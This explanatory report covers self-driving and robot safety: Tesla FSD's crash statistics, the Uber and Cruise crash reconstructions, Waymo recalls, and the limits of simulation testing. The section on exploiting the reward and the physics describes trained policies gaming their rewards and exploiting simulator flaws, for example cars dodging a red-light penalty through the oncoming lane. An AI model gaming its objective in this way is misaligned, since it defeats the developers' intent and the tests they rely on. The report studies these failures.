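Crash records measure only the combined effect of how often the software makes an error and how often the driver fails to catch it. Software that makes an error every 1,000 miles, with a driver who catches 99 percent of them, would have one crash per 100,000 miles. If the software improved to one error every 10,000 miles but the driver became less attentive and caught only 90 percent, the crash rate would not change. This is plausible, because a driver who hasn't seen the car make a mistake for months has less reason to expect one.

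How much the driver can do to prevent a crash also depends on the kind of error. A car that drifts slowly toward a curb gives the driver several seconds to react, but in some of the wrong-way incidents the driver had little notice or opportunity to intervene. Sudden errors therefore probably make up a larger share of NHTSA's crash files than of all the errors the software makes. Warnings can also affect whether drivers intervene. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert for degraded FSD from red to yellow and removed its chime. If drivers responded to the new alert less often, crashes could rise even though the driving policy was the same.

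Two of the former employees who spoke to Reuters said they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the videos, but the accounts are consistent with the arithmetic. Tesla received footage of these near misses, but there was no crash to report.

Takeovers are still an imperfect record of errors, because drivers also intervene when the car would have been fine. Screens in the Utah office displayed the miles between interventions, and one former employee said the figure went "up and down like the stock market," with no consistent improvement. Changes in the software, drivers or roads could have contributed to these swings.

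### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla argues that the driver and the software should be judged together. It told European regulators that evaluating FSD only on how it performs maneuvers would ignore driver monitoring, warnings and the driver's ability to take over. Judging the two together is a reasonable way to assess a supervised product, but not to assess the software on its own.

In 2025 Tesla executives said that FSD was ten times safer than the average driver. The company later removed its older Autopilot system from the comparison and now claims that FSD is seven times safer. In Tesla's baseline figures from February 2026, manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had a major collision about every 2.2 million miles. Those without the features had one every 855,000 miles, and the estimate for all US drivers was one every 660,000 miles.

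Tesla's comparison with all US drivers has a serious flaw because it used different kinds of crashes for each group. Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but the federal figure covered crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow, many of them too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the older calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups, and FSD's apparent advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold. He did not conclude that FSD is three times safer, because other problems remained. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, so the Teslas are more likely to have modern safety equipment. Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds of it, while NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds.

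According to a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Tesla may also miss crashes that destroy a car's communication equipment, because it detects crashes from data its cars send automatically. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called Tesla's report "marketing puffery" and "not a serious safety analysis."

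In explaining its method, Tesla says the tow-away data were the federal source that most closely matched its definition of a major collision. That doesn't answer Reuters' point that the same federal data identify crashes with airbag deployments. Tesla's argument that the most direct comparison is between FSD and manually driven Teslas is better, because both groups have similar cars and the same method of detecting crashes. This removes most of the problems with car age and crash definitions.

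The main weakness of that comparison is that drivers choose when to use FSD. Suppose FSD and manual driving are equally safe, with one crash per 4 million miles in easy conditions and one per million in hard conditions. If 90 percent of FSD miles but only 50 percent of manual miles are driven in easy conditions, FSD will have 0.325 crashes per million miles and manual driving 0.625. FSD would then appear 48 percent safer, which is within Tesla's reported range of 40 to 69 percent, even though the two are equally safe. These numbers are invented, so they show only that selection could explain a lot of the difference. Tesla calls its results observational associations, not causal estimates.

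A newer comparison, covering five EU countries from April to July 2026, has the same limitation. The car website zecar recommends treating it with caution until outside researchers or regulators can verify it.

### Cameras, drivers or training?

Relying on cameras alone is a plausible explanation for the visibility crashes. Radar measures distance with radio waves, which sun glare doesn't affect and fog weakens only slightly, so it might have detected the vehicles that FSD missed. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us," which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. But radar can't detect the color of a traffic light. The lack of radar also doesn't fully explain the missing warnings, since a camera-only car could still detect that its view was poor and alert the driver.

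Ott reports that Tesla usually responds to regulators and courts by saying it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Tesla also points to 513 million lane changes under FSD in North America, of which only 2.5 percent came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. A low rate of warnings could mean that drivers were attentive or that the monitor missed some who weren't. NHTSA has also questioned Tesla about its publicity, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk. When an owner asked about texting while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Driver inattention can explain why an error such as running a red light led to a crash, but not why the car made the error.

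Speeding is the failure that looks most like something FSD learned by imitating people, because human drivers often speed. Five former labelers told Reuters that speeding appeared regularly in FSD clips. But some of it is deliberate. Tesla introduced an aggressive mode called "Mad Max" and asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected limit to match surrounding traffic. From the outside, speeding copied from human drivers would look the same as speeding that engineers tuned the system to do.

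The red-light incidents are even harder to attribute. A policy with causal confusion might learn to start moving when the cars in the next lane do, even if only their light has turned green. The system might also misread the signal, and some complaints say that the car's screen showed the wrong color. The cluster of incidents at Joppa suggests that something about that intersection, such as the placement of its lights, contributed. Imitation could still be a cause, but the public evidence doesn't favor it over other explanations.

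Former labelers also said that each FSD update improved some behaviors and made others worse. This is a known risk of retraining one shared network, and it resembles the random-seed result of Codevilla and colleagues. But uneven updates also happen in systems that don't use learning, and Reuters had no test results showing how large the changes were.

At least some of the data that could separate these explanations exist. For every crash in the traffic-law investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of what the system detected, what it planned to do, what warnings it gave and how the driver responded. When a car ran a red light, the timeline would show whether the system registered the light as green, which is a perception error, or registered it as red and planned to go anyway, which is a decision error. NHTSA also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

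Outsiders may never see what the investigations found. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file on the visibility crashes were redacted or were requests for redaction. Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026) found that Tesla also withholds the narrative and software version in virtually all of its nearly 4,000 federal crash reports. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) described more deaths in crashes where one of the two systems was reportedly on. Without the software version, outside researchers can't tell which trained network was driving or how Tesla had trained it.

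## Do separate software modules make failures easier to find and fix?

When a self-driving car runs a red light, a modular stack makes it easier to tell whether the car misread the signal. The perception module has to send the planner an explicit message about the light, which can be logged. After one serious crash involving Uber and another involving Cruise, investigators could identify the faulty steps from such records. But identifying a fault doesn't guarantee a lasting fix. Waymo has identified faults, changed its software, and then had the same kinds of violation again.

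### One bicycle, five modules

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates crashes but does not regulate, described in detail the software that Uber was testing in 2018. For example, suppose the car is coming up behind a cyclist in the next lane. The perception module combines readings from a lidar (laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras, and labels the object as a bicycle. Tracking links this detection to earlier ones and calculates a speed and heading. Prediction uses the label to assign a likely goal, such as continuing along the lane, and combines that goal with the object's past positions to produce several possible paths. If a predicted path crosses the car's own, planning changes the car's speed or course, and control turns the new plan into steering, throttle and braking.

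An engineer can tell a wrong label from a wrong predicted path by comparing these messages with the video. But each message leaves out information, as with the worker waving traffic past the cones. Suppose the perception module puts a 60 percent chance on a bicycle and a 40 percent chance on a person walking. If it passes on only the likelier label, the planner gets no signal to slow down for someone who may step sideways. The message also omits the rider's glance over the shoulder unless a developer has included a way to report it. An end-to-end network can in principle use that glance, but it may not produce messages that engineers can check.

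Tracking matters because a single reading from a lidar like Uber's gives a position but no speed. Software can estimate speed from two positions. If they are measured a tenth of a second apart and the distance between them is wrong by 20 centimeters, the speed will be wrong by 2 meters per second, faster than most people walk. Over a full second of tracking, the same distance error makes the speed wrong by only 0.2 meters per second.

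A test of one module compares its output with its specification. It can catch a fault inside the module, such as labeling a bicycle as a car, but not a mistake or missing case in the specification itself. Errors that spread from one module to the next are also easy to miss. For example, a planner that steers correctly around a predicted path will pass its own test even if the prediction was wrong.

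### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was traveling at about 45 miles an hour in the right lane, and she was crossing from its left. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
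|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
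| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed an object's label, it stopped using that object's tracking history. It usually treated a newly labeled vehicle or bicycle as stationary at first, then predicted that it would follow its lane. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. It could predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk only after continually labeling that person as a pedestrian, and it never labeled her as one.

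The perception module misclassified her, but the car still had room to stop. It was about 74 meters from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 meters to stop from 45 miles an hour. A prediction based on her successive positions could have started the braking in time, regardless of how the module classified her.

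Rules in the planning software then used up most of the remaining time. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her. Uber had built in a one-second pause before emergency braking, called action suppression, to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over. No alarm sounded when the pause began. When it ended, the crash was unavoidable, and Uber's design did not allow maximum braking just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually, and hit her at 39 miles an hour.

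Uber added the pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. In effect, the planning rules made up for unreliable perception by delaying the brakes, and they relied on the operator in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision-avoidance system during its tests. The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and some of the most harmful steps, such as the pause, were parts of the design working as intended.

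In response to these findings, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changes and to allow maximum braking to reduce the severity of a crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This is plausible because the changes directly address the recorded errors. But engineers had already studied this crash closely, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different object that it struggled to label.

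### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. The taxi stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what the software did, using the published technical review by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that analyzed the crash for Cruise.

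The pedestrian first walked across the taxi's lane. A learned prediction model forecast that she would be out of the way in time, so the taxi kept accelerating. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way and a Nissan was approaching. About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding, but the software did not consider that possibility. The necessary information was available, so the gap was in how Cruise had designed the software to use it.

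The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, and the taxi then tracked her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Immediate braking would have avoided contact, but the braking command came about half a second later, in response to an unidentified object rather than a tracked pedestrian.

The collision detector then registered a hit on the taxi's side, although the front bumper had struck her and a front wheel had run over her. The taxi's body had blocked much of the lidar's view of her. The software began a pullover to reach a "minimal risk condition," the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The taxi moved again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, too soon for anyone in the remote assistance center to assess the situation.

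Reuters listed two other errors that Exponent identified, one in locating the woman and one in locating the car. During the pullover, her body resisted the car's motion and caused a wheel to spin. This triggered a fault response that ended the maneuver, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

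Exponent nevertheless found no hardware or software failure. A component can run as designed and still be inadequate for the situation, which Koopman calls a functional insufficiency. The dragging might have been prevented by a better collision detector, or by a rule that, if the car had probably hit a person, kept it still until a remote worker had checked. Koopman argues for a check of this kind. The rule would be the better fix because it would also protect people when the detector made a mistake nobody had seen before.

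Although the logs were readable, the public didn't get a full account of the crash. The published technical review is redacted. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise acknowledged that one reason the state gave was that the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Waymo and school buses

Engineers can test whether a diagnosis led to a lasting repair only if the fleet keeps driving afterward. Waymo has such a fleet, and its software still produces outputs that people can read, even though its parts are trained together. But Waymo's recall reports describe the software's features and priorities rather than its networks, so outsiders can't tell which of the steps named in the reports are hand-written and which are learned.

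In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in a recall report covering 3,067 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software already had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, it sometimes registered a waiting Waymo as in the way, and the car drove past the bus to clear the road.

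According to Waymo, the features for priority vehicles were not new, and the behavior appeared only after the change to prediction. A change to one module had therefore caused a fault at its interface with another. Comparing the predictions with what road users did would not necessarily have revealed the fault, because the error was in how the car responded to the predictions. Finding it required a test of the whole system, with a stopped bus and a car that was free to move.

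Waymo diagnosed the problem fairly quickly. The new software was in wide use by mid-September, and the first event Waymo knows of happened on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and between November 5 and November 17 Waymo installed a fix that stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the road over waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

Outsiders also found cases. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report from Atlanta. The agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off. By December, the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer,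 responded that high safety standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better."

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin district counted five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. In January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and then passed it after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The same violation can have several causes, and fixing one leaves the others in place. Changing the priority between two software features would not have prevented the January violation.

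On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

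Neither point settles whether the fix helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and the period afterward is much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks, 60 percent would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2.2 to 1. The real numbers are not public because NHTSA has withheld the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA's finding does show that the fix did not end the violations.

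Waymo's point about citations is also weaker than it looks, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that Austin's school buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a violation. He counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company announces a fix. By his rough estimate, Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Axios reported that Waymo believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers. To settle this, someone would need to count both the stopped buses the cars encountered and those they passed.

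Koopman also asked whether the behavior was old or new. Waymo's report traces it to the August release, which supports his warning that millions of safe miles with earlier software may not predict what the next version will do. Modular stacks share this weakness with end-to-end networks. They make it easier to update one part at a time, but the other parts may depend on that part's old behavior in undocumented ways.

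### Flooded roads

In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the incident that prompted the recall. On April 20, an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but the car continued at reduced speed.

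A check of the perception module would probably have counted this as a success, since the software had detected the hazard. The failure came afterward, when the software didn't stop the car, and Waymo hasn't explained why. Deciding when to stop is difficult because most water on a road is harmless, and a car that stops in a fast lane for every large puddle could cause a rear-end collision. Better perception can help with that decision, but someone still has to set a rule for how deep the water must be, or how uncertain its depth, before stopping is the safer choice.

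As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain. From April 20, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. This precaution was sensible and didn't require new driving software, but it relied on predicting where flooding would occur.

In late May, Waymo suspended service in Dallas and five other cities after videos showed two of its cars in Atlanta stopping only once they were in floodwater, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. The restrictions in force did not keep the cars out of floodwater, but it is unclear whether they were on the kind of road that the recall covered, so the incident doesn't prove that the interim remedy failed. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the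 recall report.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

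Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. The two faults need different repairs, as in the earlier example of cones across a lane. Waymo can presumably tell from its logs which fault each car had, but the public report doesn't separate them.

All 13 events happened on three days, 12 of them on two. The cars ran the same driving system, so when several reach the same closure, they are likely to make the same mistake. This helps engineers by giving them several recordings of one fault, but road workers may face the same mistake from every Waymo that arrives before someone intervenes. The 13 events are therefore not independent samples of how Waymo's cars handle construction.

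Waymo's remedy addressed both stated causes. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available. It began installing the software on June 16, started to resume freeway service on June 25, and finished updating its driverless fleet by June 29.

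About four months later, on November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (dates from Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety." The department said the incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

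Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets the same day but continued tests with people behind the wheel. It said the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and it was working with state officials to resume service. Waymo's crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, but crash rates barely reflect incidents in which a car drives through a work zone without hitting anyone.

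The November incidents are strong evidence that the June remedy was incomplete. It may still have helped, since nobody has published how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly in between, and Waymo had extended its freeway service to Austin in September. Nobody has published the cause either. The software may have failed to recognize an unusual layout, prioritized the wrong hazard again, or picked up a new fault in a later update. Readable outputs should help Waymo identify which of these happened near Burlingame. To show that the next repair works, Waymo will also need results from many closures that its engineers didn't use to design the repair.

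## Which failures does simulation reveal, and which does it leave out?

Engineers can use a simulator to generate closures and test a repair on ones they didn't use to design it. Developers also use simulators for training, where a policy can come to depend on a flaw in the simulator. During testing, a flaw makes the score wrong.

### Teaching a humanoid to walk

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking controllers for two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, on a single graphics card. The controller is a neural network that reads the robot's sensors and outputs a target angle for each joint. A simple motor controller then turns each target into a torque:

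torque = *K*p × (target angle − actual angle) − *K*d × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint toward its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) also uses the G1. Its network updates the targets 50 times a second, and *K*p is 150 for the knee. A motionless knee that is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target therefore gets a torque of 15 newton-meters.

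Training starts with thousands of simulated copies of the robot and a network that can't yet walk. Each copy gets a new command every 10 seconds, such as to walk forward at half a meter per second. One command in five is to stand still. A copy earns reward for matching the commanded speed and for staying up, and loses some for leaning, crossing its feet or moving jerkily. The attempt ends if anything other than a foot touches the ground. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make rewarding actions more likely, and the copies try again. The penalties start small and grow as the robots stay up longer, because correcting how a robot moves is of little use until it can stand.

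A policy trained in one exact simulation may work only there, since the real robot's motors, weight and floor will all be slightly different. Domain randomization deals with this by changing the simulated physics between attempts. If ξ stands for the physical settings and *R* for the total reward in an attempt, training looks for the policy π with the best average:

maximize E[*R*(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from ranges that the developer chose

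The policy usually can't measure ξ directly, so it has to learn a way of walking that works across the ranges. The G1 setup with the 50-hertz controller draws friction coefficients between 0.3 and 1.0 and changes the torso's mass by −1 to +3 kilograms, on a robot of about 33 kilograms. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also moves the center of mass by up to 10 centimeters, weakens the motors to as little as 70 percent of their strength, and delays the robot's actions. Its policies then ran on a real humanoid with no further training. Seo and colleagues shoved their simulated robots every 5 to 10 seconds, and their policies also worked on real hardware.

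The robot never practiced in conditions outside these ranges. Wet ice, for example, can have a friction coefficient of 0.1 or less, well below the minimum of 0.3. Randomization also varies only quantities that the simulator already contains. If the simulated world has no loose cables, the robot can't catch its foot in one during training, whatever the friction setting.

Failures can also stay hidden within the ranges, because training maximizes average reward. A policy that falls only in the most slippery 1 percent of draws loses about 1 percent of its reward, so training may still produce that policy if it walks better in the other draws. A developer can find this weakness by testing at the extremes, but finding the cable problem requires testing a real robot or thinking of cables in advance.

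*ECO* (2026) describes a failure of this kind, in which sensor noise made a real humanoid with stiff ankle settings unstable when its foot hit the ground. The researchers softened the ankles and added noise to the simulation to match what they measured on the hardware. Seo and colleagues treat it as normal for developers to find a mismatch on the real robot, correct the simulator, and train again, which is why they care about finishing training in 15 minutes.

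### Exploiting the reward and the physics

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns reward in the simulator, whether or not the developer intended it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) gives several examples from a simulated humanoid. In one, the reward for matching a commanded speed *c* was exp(−(*c* − *v*)²/σ²), where *v* is the robot's actual speed and σ = 0.5 meters per second. This curve is almost flat near zero error, so a robot told to stand still but drifting at 0.2 meters per second still earns exp(−0.16), or 85 percent of the maximum. Stepping slightly forward is easier than balancing on the spot, so the robot crept forward whenever it should have stood still. Adding a penalty proportional to speed cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 meters per second.

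In another case, Bora removed the penalty for twisting the waist. The robot then walked with its waist turned to the 45-degree limit at every step. This policy earned more reward than the corrected one and fell less often (2.8 percent against 5.3 percent), so anyone looking only at those statistics would have chosen the flawed version. On a real robot, constantly pressing a joint against its stop could damage the joint.

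Policies can also exploit flaws in the simulated physics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an early case in which simulated creatures, evolved to swim, exploited errors in how the program calculated motion. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their early cars took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage, until the researchers added a limit on tire friction.

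Some cars also learned to avoid the penalty for running a red light. The simulator represented the light as a line across the lane entering the intersection, and a car lost reward for crossing it. These cars drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

The simulator a policy was trained in will tend to score exploits like these well. A second simulator, with different flaws, can expose them. The Tartu researchers moved their policies to CARLA and inspected 110 red-light violations there. About 16 percent came from the oncoming-lane trick. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike the training simulator, also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red. The policies made no real progress in CARLA until training included domain randomization, which varied the steering and acceleration by up to 10 percent either way.

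### Self-play

The Tartu project tried to build on GIGAFLOW, a driving simulator from Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how GIGAFLOW was used to train a policy without any human driving data. In self-play, a policy learns by interacting with copies of itself. Each simulated world holds up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by one network. They have different destinations, and their rewards give different weights to collisions, red lights and other factors, so some drive cautiously and a few drive against the traffic.

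A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving. It takes under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors and costs less than $5 per million kilometers. The resulting policy beat the previous best systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In a long test in GIGAFLOW, it averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents. For reference, the paper gives a rate of one police-reported crash every 829,000 kilometers for American drivers.

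The two figures measure different things. In the long test, the researchers reduced the random disturbances, and every road user was a copy of the same policy, set to put safety first. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, so it could not fail by misreading a camera image. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that the work took place entirely in simulation and that claims about real roads will need methods for transferring the policy. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended self-play to policies that work from images.

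Copies of one policy can also develop habits that human drivers don't share. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line. None ended in a collision, but in 59 percent the car on the main road gave way. A policy trained with cars that give way like this may pull out in front of a human driver who has the right of way. Self-play hides the problem because every car follows the same habit. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behavior one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

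The Tartu policies drove much worse than GIGAFLOW's, with a CARLA driving score of 29 against 93 on one set of routes. This doesn't refute the Apple results, because the Tartu network with the higher route completion on that set was about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and was trained on 57 years of driving.

### Four ways to test a car

The closed-loop test that needs the fewest resources replays a recorded scene and lets the policy drive one of the cars. The other road users keep to their recorded paths, so if the policy brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may drive into the policy's car.

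Reactive traffic replaces the recorded drivers with software. Many benchmarks use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets each car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. This lets the car behind brake when the policy's car slows, but it creates other problems. The GIGAFLOW policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios on Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings. The researchers found that simulated traffic caused about 104 of them, for example by swerving into the policy's car, and that another 78 began with two road users already overlapping. They judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault, so counting all 187 as the policy's failures would overstate them almost fortyfold.

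Both kinds of test can skip perception by giving the policy a list of objects. Sensor simulation produces the camera images and laser readings that the car would receive. One method reconstructs a scene from recordings, but Waymo says these reconstructions break down visually if the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because the original cameras did not capture everything visible from the new position.

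A learned world model fills in those parts. This neural network predicts what the sensors will register next, given what the car does. Waymo's model, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a huge range of videos. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the road users, or turn ordinary dashcam footage into a scene with matching laser data. Waymo's examples include a truck facing the wrong way, a tornado and an elephant.

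The case for this kind of testing is strong because no company could responsibly arrange for trucks to drive at its cars on public roads, and waiting for it to happen naturally is slow. If it happens once per million miles, collecting 1,000 encounters takes a billion miles of driving, about five times what Waymo's driverless fleet had covered by February 2026. In simulation, a developer can run 1,000 variations as soon as someone has described the hazard.

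But being able to generate a hazard doesn't guarantee that the software will handle it. Waymo's February examples included a flooded cul-de-sac, and in April one of its cars kept driving when it reached a flooded road. Nobody outside the company knows whether Waymo had tested the software on similar scenes, or whether the simulated water looked enough like real water. Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely the generated sensor data match real readings. There may be few real laser readings of elephants to compare with the generated ones.

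World models can also drift, as cloned policies do, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a published model of a four-legged robot. Versions trained to predict one step ahead were more accurate at one step, but after two seconds their error was 2.6 times that of versions trained on their own longer predictions.

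Better predictions did not reliably lead to better walking, either. Singh made 18 copies of the model with extra training, and all predicted the robot's motion one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original. Policies trained inside 13 of them still failed when Singh moved them to a conventional physics simulator. One likely difficulty is that the only data released with the model contain no falls, so a network trained on them has no examples of falling. The audit covered one robot and used no hardware, but it shows why a developer shouldn't approve a world model just because its next-frame predictions look right.

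### When the test is wrong

A conventional physics engine can also produce the wrong result. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces one such error in a benchmark for robot arms. A policy placed a can in a basket and let go. The engine wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about two centimeters and corrected the overlap in a single 4-millisecond step. The can shot out at 22 meters per second, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the policy.

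On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of the policy's 44 failures included a false contact of this kind. Some of those 40 would have failed anyway. When the researchers replayed the affected episodes with a limit on how fast the engine could push objects apart, the success rate rose only from 83.1 to 87.3 percent. In some successful episodes, the can flew up and landed back in the basket, so the error could go unnoticed. After the researchers corrected the cause, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before.

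One of Bora's tests gave misleading results because of how the pushes were timed, a mistake that accurate physics wouldn't have prevented. The test started many simulated robots together, waited a fixed time, and pushed them all. A push of 0.5 meters per second from one side knocked over 88 percent of them, while a push four times as strong knocked over 50 percent. The robots were walking in step, so each push hit them all at the same point in their stride. Adding more robots would only have made the wrong result more precise. With randomly timed pushes, averaged over four directions, the weaker push knocked over 3 percent of walking robots and the stronger one 47 percent.

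### Estimating the rate of rare crashes

A simulator that copied ordinary traffic perfectly would spend nearly all its time on uneventful trips. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test, then corrects for the change. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* on the road and *g*(*x*) its probability in the test. After *N* simulated trips:

estimated crash rate = (1/*N*) × the sum of *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) over the trips that crashed

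For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000, and the car hits one in 100 of these pedestrians. The true rate is one crash per 10 million trips, so a simulator that included these pedestrians at their real frequency would need about a billion trips to produce 100 crashes. If the developer puts the pedestrian in half of all trips, 20,000 trips are enough. The developer then weights each crash by the pedestrian's real frequency divided by the simulated one, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.00002/20,000, or one in 10 million.

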